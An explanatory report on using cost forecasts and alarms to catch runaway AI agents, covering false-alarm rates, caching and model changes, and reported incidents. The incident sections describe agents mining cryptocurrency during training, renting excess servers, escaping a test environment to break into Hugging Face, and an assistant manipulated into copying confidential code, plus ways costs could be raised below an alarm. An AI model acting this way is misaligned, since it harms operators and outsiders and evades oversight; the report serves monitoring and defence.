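Suppose a company sets a daily limit per person that 5% of daily totals exceed. If the totals are lognormal and their natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the limit is about 5.2 times the median. When everyone's spending doubles, the limit is only about 2.6 times the new median, and 17% of daily totals exceed it. After a second doubling, 40% do. At OpenAI's rate of growth, the company would have eight times as many alarms after two months, even if no agent had misbehaved.

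Recalculating the limit every day from the previous month's records would help, but the records would be half a month old on average. With spending doubling every month, about 9% of daily totals would still exceed the limit instead of 5%.

Daily spending varies more among OpenAI's researchers than this example assumes. In mid-August, the 90th percentile was over $7,000 a day, about 12 times the median, which implies a σ of about 1.9. For 5% of such daily totals to exceed a limit, it would have to be 23 times the median, or roughly $14,000 a day. Growth would push fewer people over that limit, but a typical researcher's agent could waste thousands of dollars a day without setting off an alarm.

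The table shows how often costs exceed a limit after they all rise by the same factor, if 5% exceeded it before the rise. The first column uses the spread in costs that Smékal found when one model repeated the same task.

| All costs rise by | Repeats of one task (σ = 0.29) | Example above (σ = 1) | OpenAI researchers' daily totals (σ = 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19% | 8% | 6% |
| A factor of 2 | 76% | 17% | 10% |
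| A factor of 4 | Over 99% | 40% | 18% |

An operator can set a tight limit for a familiar task, but tight limits are the most sensitive to changes in cost. A new version of the agent program could easily raise costs by 25%, which would nearly quadruple the alarms in the first column and hardly affect those in the last.

### Daily totals, sessions and requests

OpenAI's figures are daily totals for each person, which can rise even if every run costs the same as before. A researcher who starts using four agents at once instead of one may spend four times as much without exceeding any limit on a single run. Much of the growth seems to come from this kind of increased use. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organization, and more researchers were running at least four agents at the same time.

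Individual tasks are getting longer too. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports a nearly tenfold increase during the first half of 2026 in the share of Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. A fixed limit per run would gradually produce more alarms, but a forecast that takes the task into account could allow for longer tasks.

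Growth also differs between departments. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median OpenAI employee's output tokens rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. If a company raised everyone's limit by the average increase, its researchers would trigger too many alarms and its lawyers' limit would be too loose to be useful.

The best public data on the cost of ordinary use come from *TraceLab*, for which Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their own work over about eight months. The logs cover 4,265 sessions, which would cost about $40,400 at list prices. A *session* is one continuing conversation with an agent, made up of one or more *requests*. The agent works on each request until it replies to the user, so a request is closer to an agent run than a session is.

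| Cost | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | $0.61 | $9.70 | $13.40 | $178 |
| One request | $0.33 | $1.01 | $2.44 | $9.33 |

The 99th percentile is 292 times the median for sessions and 28 times the median for requests. Both distributions fit a lognormal curve fairly well up to the 99th percentile, with σ at about 2.4 for sessions and 1.5 for requests. An operator who wanted alarms on 5% of sessions would need a limit of about 50 times the median, compared with about 12 times the median for alarms on 5% of requests.

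The difference comes from how people use the software. Half of the sessions contained one request, while one in a hundred contained 137 or more. An alarm on session cost would mostly flag people who keep the same conversation open for days. Measuring each request separately would remove many of these false alarms without requiring a better forecast.

Zhu and colleagues didn't check which expensive sessions were runaway, so the $178 sessions may include some loops. The developers were members or associates of a research group that studies AI systems, so their habits may differ from those of other programmers.

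Some legitimate use would exceed almost any limit. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* describes a programmer at OpenAI who ran 100 Codex agents for 30 days to review code changes, look for security flaws and write fixes. The agents made 7.6 million requests to the model, and OpenAI covered the cost as a research investment. They cost about $43,000 a day, close to the $50,000 that Mandiant's accounting agent spent in under an hour. An alarm based on the daily total would barely distinguish the two cases, although the accounting agent spent money about 28 times as fast.

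### Changes that affect every run at once

Many causes of false alarms affect all runs on the same day, so the alarms are not independent. An operator whose limit usually produces about 50 a day can't rely on that number when planning, because several hundred may arrive in one morning after weeks of normal numbers.

**New models.** When a company changes models, adjusting its limits by comparing price lists can fail, because the model with the lower list price sometimes costs more to use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair of eight models on each of nine collections of questions. This reversal occurred in 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%). For example, Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but its total bill was 22% higher.

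A company that switched from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3 Flash and cut its limits by 78% would therefore have set them about 5.5 times too low. If costs had a σ of 1 and the old limits flagged 5% of normal queries, the new limits would flag just over half of them.

The main cause is *thinking tokens*, which a model generates while reasoning, before it writes its answer. Providers charge for them even when users can't see them. On one math problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. When Chen and colleagues excluded the cost of thinking tokens, the average number of reversals per collection fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

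The most extreme reversal in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, in which the model that looked cheaper cost 28 times as much, is less typical. It seems to compare a model that reasons at length with one that doesn't. Among models that all used extended reasoning, the paper gives an example in which the gap was 6.2 times. The first version of the paper covered only single questions. The revised version adds agent tasks, and 32% of its comparisons were reversals.

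Token limits don't transfer well between models either, because models split text into tokens differently. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a system for choosing a model for each tool-calling task, found that the same prompts produced about twice as many tokens with Qwen-3.5-9B as with GPT models. An operator who switched from a GPT model to Qwen-3.5-9B and kept the old token limit would in effect halve it.

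Smékal's trial of thinking effort showed that the same model can cost more when its settings change. According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 5 that specify neither effort nor thinking get high effort and adaptive thinking by default. An operator who relies on defaults could see costs jump after moving to a model with different ones, without having changed any settings.

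Prices can also depend on how quickly the customer wants a reply. According to daily.dev, the 100 Codex agents cost $1.3 million a month with the faster, more expensive service and would have cost about $300,000 without it. Switching it on would more than quadruple the bill without making any agent less efficient.

**Agent software.** *Switchcraft* accidentally shows how one line of software can affect every run. The test program required models to call a tool in every reply, so on multi-turn conversations most models kept calling tools until they reached the step limit, with a median of 21 calls. Kimi K2.5's interface didn't enforce the requirement, so the model could finish with a text reply, and its median was two calls.

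Alarms on those runs would arguably have been correct, since the models were using tokens without making progress. But the alarms would all have had the same cause, so reading the logs one by one would have wasted time.

The agent program also adds costs. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyzes a day of activity from three deployed systems, including a coding agent with 35,037 sessions and a search agent with 141,376. The programs added their own text to the context and made extra calls to the model, and the researchers treat these additions as a major cost. An update that lengthens the standard instructions or adds a checking step will make every run more expensive.

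**Lost caching.** In Zhu and colleagues' logs, providers served 95.7% of input tokens from the cache, and these tokens accounted for 59.5% of the total cost even at the discounted price. If caching had failed completely, the same work at the full input price would have cost more than six times as much. After an increase of that size, about 34% of requests would exceed a limit that 5% normally exceed. An operator with 1,000 requests a day would get about 340 alarms instead of 50.

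Smaller losses are common when people take breaks. Calls begin to miss the cache after a pause of about five minutes, and almost all miss it after an hour. If a developer comes back from lunch to a 400,000-token conversation with one of Anthropic's Opus models, processing it again and writing it back to the cache costs $2.50, whereas reading it from the cache would have cost $0.20. In the logs, 90% of complete requests cost less than that one call.

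Breaks add little to the total bill. Zhu and colleagues estimate that keeping the cache through every break would have saved at most 12.8%. But the extra cost falls on the first call after a break, so an alarm that checks each call for unusual spending would go off whenever a team returned from lunch or a long meeting.

**Child agents.** A software update that makes an agent hand parts of its work to child agents can multiply the cost of a run. If a parent and four children each use as much as the old single agent, the run will cost five times as much, perhaps in exchange for a faster answer. Running several agents at once is already fairly common. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users had three or more running at some point each week, but they don't report how much this adds to the cost of a task.

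**Billing errors.** A live meter that counted cached tokens twice, as the ledger in *Harness or Model?* did, could produce as many alarms as a complete loss of caching, but the extra cost would not be real. Comparing the meter with the provider's invoice would reveal the error.

Repetition checks that don't compare results could also raise many false alarms, because agents often wait for slow commands. Codex often uses the write_stdin tool for this, and that tool accounted for about 61,000 of the 253,000 Codex tool calls that Zhu and colleagues could time.

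### Separating a general shift from a runaway run

An operator can detect many of these changes by looking at all the day's runs together. The simplest measure is the median ratio of actual to forecast cost. If it is normally 1 and suddenly rises to 6, something has probably changed that affects all runs. With 1,000 requests a day that vary as much as those in Zhu and colleagues' logs, a 20% rise in the median would be about three times its normal random variation.

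The operator can divide each run's ratio of actual to forecast cost by the day's median ratio before comparing it with the limit. If caching fails and a typical run costs 6 times its forecast, a run at 6 times no longer sets off an alarm, but a run at 100 times still does. This works best if the change affects the cost of all runs by a similar factor. If it affects only one model or one version of the agent program, the operator should calculate a separate median for each model or version.

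The correction would also hide a fault that makes every agent loop. Most of the models in *Switchcraft* ran to the step limit, so none of their runs would have looked unusual compared with the others. A sudden rise in the median therefore needs its own alarm, and someone should read ten typical logs before accepting the higher level as normal. That is enough to find a fault that appears in nearly all of them.

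Planned changes are easier to handle because an operator can first run the new model or software on a small set of familiar tasks and use the results to adjust the forecasts. TokenCast's transfer tests suggest that a new model may need more than 20 tasks. The operator can also run the old and new versions side by side for a few days to see whether costs have risen because of the software or because users have started giving it harder work.

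### Job limits on supercomputers

For decades, users of many shared supercomputers have estimated how long each job will run when they submit it. The scheduler uses the estimate to fit short jobs into gaps between long ones, a practice called *backfilling*, and kills any job that is still running when its estimated time is up.

Users have a reason to ask for more time than they expect to need. If a job that should take four hours gets killed after five, the user may lose all the results and have to wait in the queue again. Asking for 12 hours avoids that, and the worst likely consequence is a later start. An operator who turns a user's or an agent's forecast into a budget cap creates the same incentive.

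Mu'alem and Feitelson (2001) studied backfilling on IBM SP2 supercomputers and found that users' estimates were often far too high. To their surprise, they also found that backfilling worked better when users overestimated substantially. A system manager who looked only at the scheduler's performance would therefore have seen little reason to discourage padding.

Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004), in *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?*, tested whether users' estimates were inaccurate only because users feared having their jobs killed. They asked users of a supercomputer in San Diego for a second estimate, promised not to kill jobs that exceeded it, and offered a reward for accuracy. Some users gave much better estimates, but the average improvement was modest, evidently because many people don't know how long their jobs will take. Agents may also be unable to predict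 their token use, since their forecasts were poor even in trials where nothing depended on them.

The most useful solution came from Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson (2007), in *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather than User Runtime Estimates*. Their system still killed a job when it reached the user's estimate, but the scheduler planned with a separate forecast, the average running time of the same user's last two jobs. If a job outlasted the forecast, the scheduler raised the forecast and let the job continue. In simulations this improved both accuracy and performance. They also argued against the belief that inaccurate estimates are good for scheduling.

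An agent system could set its alarm from recent costs and its cap from a more generous estimate. Suppose a user's last two runs cost $3 and $5, and the user requests a $30 cap on the next. The forecast is $4, so an alarm at three times the forecast would go off at $12. If the run turns out to be legitimate, it can continue. Because the alarm doesn't depend on the requested cap, the user has no reason to raise or lower the request to influence it. Two runs are far too few to calibrate the false-alarm rate, so the factor of three would have to come from a larger set of past forecast errors.

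Tsafrir and colleagues found that, for forecasting how long a job would run, using recent jobs mattered more than searching the history for similar ones. That is encouraging for operators whose costs change every month. But supercomputer users often submit the same program many times in a row, while an agent's next task may have little in common with its last. The study also used its forecasts to schedule jobs, not to find faulty ones, so it doesn't show whether a job that ran longer than forecast was likely to be stuck.

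### What frequent false alarms do to responders

Some of the best evidence on how people respond to constant alarms comes from hospitals. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms, and audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. They judged 88.8% of the 12,671 alarms they examined for irregular heart rhythms to be false.

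Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In the intensive care unit, 87% of the clinical alarms needed no action, and on an ordinary ward 99% needed none. Nurses took longer to respond when they had received more of these alarms in the previous two hours. Since nobody assigned the alarms at random, part of the delay may have come from a heavier workload. A burst of false alarms could still slow the response to a real one soon afterward.

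Many alarms that need no action are technically correct. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed analysts who monitor company networks for attacks. The analysts attributed many of their false alarms to legitimate activity that matched the detection rule, such as an administrator doing unusual but authorized work. Overrun alarms on hard tasks and approved fleets of agents are similar, because the run has in fact cost more than expected. Measuring cost more accurately won't prevent these alarms, but a record of who approved the work might.

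An operator could reduce the responder's workload by grouping alarms that share a model, a software version or a cache failure, and showing each group as one problem. The responder should still be able to inspect the individual alarms, because a runaway run could be among the 340 that arrive on the day caching fails. Sorting each group by cost relative to the day's median would put the most unusual runs at the top.

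Detectors for unusual cloud charges are the closest commercial equivalent to an overrun alarm, but there is little public evidence on their accuracy. Amazon's version lets customers mark an alert as a real anomaly, a mistake or planned activity. These labels could show how often flagged spending is legitimate, but Amazon doesn't publish the totals.

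## What cost forecasts would have caught in reported incidents

Companies, researchers and bystanders have described a few runaway runs in enough detail to ask whether a cost bound would have triggered an alert before anyone noticed the problem. That depends mostly on what the agent consumed and how soon its operator could see that consumption.

### A loop at four calls a second

The accounting agent in Mandiant's report was assigned to reconcile anomalies in a ledger, and it could read and change its company's billing databases. According to Churchill, the tool it used to format records failed on the corrupted value, and the agent kept trying to force a correction instead of stopping or asking for help. Besides running up the $50,000 bill, it disrupted live business transactions. Churchill doesn't say what alerted the company.

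At an even rate, 15,000 calls in an hour is just over four per second, and $50,000 is about $3.33 per call. The run would have reached a $50 bound after 15 calls, within four seconds. If instead the cost per call rose steadily from almost nothing, as it might with a growing context, the first $50 would have paid for about 470 calls and lasted almost two minutes. Either way, the alarm would have come with 99.9% of the money unspent.

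The forecast wouldn't have needed to be accurate. Churchill gives no figure for a normal run, but if one cost $5 and the company had set the bound at 1,000 times that, the agent would have passed it after six minutes. A simple limit on calls would have worked too. Churchill imagines one that stops the agent at its 200th call, which it would have reached after about 48 seconds, having spent about $670.

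Whether the meter counted tokens or dollars could have mattered more. exe.dev gives a price of $5 per million tokens for Opus 4.5's fresh input, so $3.33 buys about 667,000 tokens. Either the agent was sending very large contexts, or much of the money went to another paid service. Churchill describes the calls as high-cost but doesn't name the service that charged for them. If it wasn't the model provider, a token meter would have recorded only part of the spending, and a limit in dollars would have been safer.

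At that speed, the bound would have had to pause the agent automatically instead of waiting for somebody to respond. An early pause would probably also have prevented most of the disruption to transactions. But spending doesn't measure that kind of harm. A bad change to a billing database costs about as much to make as a good one, and the agent could have made a bad one in its first 15 calls.

### Servers that a token meter would miss

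DN42 is a hobby network whose members practice running the kind of equipment that connects the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an incident there from the members' side. On May 9, 2026, an AI agent asked DN42's administrators for an account so that it could build an index of the network. The agent said its user had set a deadline for the following week, when the agent's access to Amazon Web Services (AWS) would expire.

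For the scan, the agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load-balancing equipment, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). It then deployed the same template repeatedly, creating another set each time. People discussing the case online estimated that a $5-a-month server could have handled the scan.

The operator noticed when the charges reached their credit card, and shut the agent down after about a day. They reported a bill of $6,531.30, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894. Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, points out that these figures come from Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements. The email that reported the bill also asked for donations, so the operator had a motive to exaggerate.

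A token forecast might have missed the servers. An agent needs only a short command to deploy a template, whether the servers cost $5 a month or about $270 an hour, as these did. Many of the tools companies use to limit agent spending also miss server costs. Kelly gives the example of Helicone, whose spending limits apply to calls to model providers. Waxell's own budget policy also counts spending on models, not cloud charges.

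The token count might still have been high for other reasons. During its day of activity, the agent built a website about the behavior of people in DN42's chat channel, and members tried "tarpits" (traps meant to make a language model do useless work) on the agent. If any of this had set off an overrun alarm, anyone who opened the log to investigate would probably have found the servers, even though they hadn't caused the alarm.

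A count of running servers would have been a better measure. An operator who expected one small server could have received an alert at the first deployment, because AWS records server launch requests within minutes, as InfoQ notes. But at a company where agents rent servers all day, an alert on every new server would cause too many false alarms to be useful, and the operator would need a forecast of how many servers each task should use.

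It is debatable how much of this was resource acquisition. The operator had given the agent full access to the AWS account, so the first five servers were wasteful but arguably authorized. It is much harder to believe anybody wanted the duplicates. They look more like the result of a loop in which each repetition added very little to the token bill but a lot to the server bill. A program that compared each deployment with the previous ones could have caught this without price data.

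Fixed limits would also have worked. Amazon lets customers cap the number of servers in an account or block large ones, and it checks these rules on each request. A rule against 48-processor servers would have stopped the agent's first deployment. Kelly rightly objects that such rules don't depend on what a run has already spent, but that would hardly have mattered here.

### When the charges become visible

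A spending alarm can't respond to charges that haven't been recorded yet. According to the Amazon documentation that Kelly quotes, AWS updates the figures in its budget tool up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and the underlying billing data at least once a day. Amazon warns that customers may incur further charges before a notification arrives.

The table shows how much each agent would have spent by the time a $50 alarm went off, assuming the accounting agent spent at a constant rate over one hour and the DN42 agent did so over 24 hours.

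| Delay before a charge becomes visible | Accounting agent | DN42 agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $50 |
| 5 minutes | About $4,200 | About $73 |
| 1 hour | All $50,000 | About $320 |
| 8 hours | All $50,000 | About $2,200 |
| 12 hours | All $50,000 | About $3,300 |
| 24 hours | All $50,000 | All $6,531 |

A better forecast saves little money when delays are this long. On the DN42 bill, raising the bound from $50 to $500 would have cost the operator an extra $450, while an eight-hour delay would have cost about $2,200.

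Nobody has shown that the operator in the DN42 incident had set up a budget alert, so it isn't evidence that such alerts are too slow in practice. A second incident that InfoQ describes is closer to a test. A three-person agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude models, which cost $14,000 in one day. This wasn't a runaway agent, but the agency's usual bill was very easy to forecast. The agency had expected to pay under $100 for its chatbot. If the attackers spent at an even rate, they would have passed that amount in about ten minutes. According to InfoQ, the first warning was again the charge to the credit card.

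An operator can estimate costs during a run instead of waiting for the bill. Model providers report the number of tokens with each reply, so the agent program can multiply by the list price and keep a running total. Kelly describes Helicone doing this. For servers, the operator can multiply the number running by their hourly price. These estimates leave out discounts and some charges, such as those for network traffic, but an estimate that is 20% wrong after one minute is far more useful for an alarm than an exact figure the next day.

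A live total also lets the operator set a separate limit for each run, which an account-wide bill doesn't. As Kelly notes, a limit on a shared account can stop every other job that uses the account.

### Mining on processors already allocated

The agent ROME consumed resources that its developers were already paying for. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, describes how they trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and the developers' software adjusts it according to how well it did. In some attempts, ROME mined cryptocurrency on the graphics processors it was running on. In another, it opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. Neither was part of any task it had been given.

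Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, and when the developers compared the times with ROME's logs, they found that the agent had started the activity itself. They write that their first sign of trouble came from these alerts rather than from the training curves, the graphs that show whether training is going well.

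A forecast of the bill would probably not have revealed the mining, because the developers had already allocated the processors and mining on them didn't add a new charge. *Let It Flow* says that mining increased operating costs, but the increase would have come from lost training time. If mining took 1% of the processors' time, a 100-hour training run would take about 101 hours, and few people would investigate an extra hour.

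A token forecast wouldn't have helped much either, since starting a mining program takes only a few commands. Total processor use is more promising but hard to forecast. Training processors are supposed to be busy, so high use alone isn't suspicious. Many also sit idle at times, because most attempts at a task finish quickly and the processors then wait for the few that take much longer. Mining during those times would have pushed use well above the forecast. However, ROME's training system fills such gaps by moving processors between jobs, so the forecast would have had to account for every move.

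Measuring processor time separately for each attempt would make mining much easier to detect, because an agent that is fixing a small bug and running its tests shouldn't need a graphics processor for an hour. But with so many attempts, even a rarely triggered alarm would produce many false alarms. The developers trained ROME on more than a million recorded runs, and checking a million of them against a bound that only 0.1% of normal runs exceed would have produced about 1,000 false alarms.

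The firewall checked for a known sign of mining, so it could detect the activity whether the agent used one processor or a hundred, as long as the mining program had to contact other computers. Cost is a better signal for waste that stays inside the system, so neither alarm could replace the other.

### Many agents and one overloaded service

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several warning signs from the two months before.

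The agents had access to an internal service that supplied software packages. In May, some began using it to leave messages for each other. Around May 26, an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security monitor raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

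Continued heavy traffic from agents made the package service unavailable late on July 4. After another alert on July 5, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline, blocked some kinds of access and let the tests resume on July 7. The agents found another way out on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and began to contain it on July 20.

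The outage was the clearest sign of excessive consumption, and it came a week after the security alert. An alarm on the service's total traffic might have gone off between the two, since the heavy use was sustained, but OpenAI's account gives no daily figures. Another alarm might not have changed the outcome. The responders had already linked the agents' activity to a test and left it running, and heavy traffic from a test is easier to excuse than a scan of the internal network. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

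Individual runs may not have looked expensive. OpenAI describes the agents' combined traffic but doesn't say how much any one agent sent. If 500 agents each made 40 more requests an hour than usual, the service would receive 20,000 extra requests an hour, yet each agent's increase could easily fall within the normal variation of a long cybersecurity task. Some runs may even have cost less than forecast, because the agents shared tools and results that each would otherwise have had to produce itself.

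An operator with many agents needs a bound on the use of each shared service as well as on each run. Total use of a service can reveal a small change in behavior across hundreds of runs, but it doesn't identify the runs responsible. In this incident, many workloads used the same login for the package service, so a meter on that login would have recorded the traffic without showing which agents had sent it.

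An overrun alarm on a single run might have helped much earlier. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't reach. The agent reasoned for a long time, then tried to break into the package service to get internet access. That run could well have exceeded a forecast for filling in a spreadsheet, and anyone who read the log would have seen the attempted break-in two months before the incident. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tokens the run used, and many ordinary attempts at difficult tasks in training also run long.

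### Correct answers at up to 658 times the cost

Sometimes high cost is the only visible sign that something is wrong. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an experiment that induced agents to make long series of unnecessary calls to external tools. This raised the cost of a task by up to 658 times, but the agents still completed their tasks, so an operator who checked only the results would have had no reason to investigate.

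A bound at a few times the forecast would easily catch a 658-fold cost increase, but a fixed dollar bound might miss it. If the task normally costs one cent, the inflated run costs $6.58, far below the $50 bound that would have worked for the accounting agent.

An attacker could avoid the alarm by raising costs less. Suppose an operator runs a ten-cent task 10,000 times a month and sets the alarm at three times the forecast for each run. An attacker who raises the cost to 29 cents per run never triggers it, but the monthly bill goes from $1,000 to $2,900. A limit on total spending would catch this, and could also catch a small change in the behavior of many agents.

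Neither bound would help if somebody had tampered with the tool before the operator began using it, because every past run used to make the forecast would include the extra calls. Running the same tasks with a different tool would reveal them.

### Which incidents become public

Expensive incidents are more likely to attract attention and make headlines. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its title from the accounting agent, although much of the article is about attackers who use AI or target it.

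The same article describes a failure that wasn't runaway behavior and that a cost alarm would probably have missed. During a security assessment, Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorized test. The assistant then used its existing permissions to copy confidential code to an outside account the testers controlled, on a website the company had approved. Copying code takes only a few commands, so the run could have cost less than an ordinary programming task.

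Runaway behavior that costs little can also go unnoticed. ROME's mining was discovered because it set off a firewall, and a pointless calculation inside the training servers that used the same amount of processor time might never have been discovered. An agent that loops for two minutes and then recovers may add a few cents to the bill, which gives its operator little reason to look for the loop.

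The share of published cases that a cost bound would have caught isn't a detection rate. Suppose 1,000 runs go wrong in a month, and a cost bound would catch only the 30 that cost more than $5,000. Its detection rate would be 3%. But if those 30 are the only ones anybody finds out about, the bound would catch 100% of the known cases.

The published cases don't provide a false-alarm rate either, because none of the accounts compares the runaway run with all the ordinary runs by the same agents. A $50 bound would have stopped the accounting agent almost immediately, but if the company's normal month-end reconciliation costs $60, the bound would have stopped that too. *Beyond Max Tokens* compares normal and inflated costs more clearly, but the researchers caused the overruns themselves, so the results can't show how often agents overspend in ordinary use.

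Published cases come disproportionately from operators who had no effective limit on what their agents were consuming, because a loop that a cap stops at $20 rarely makes the news. For an operator who already limits calls, servers and spending, a forecast would probably help less than these cases suggest.
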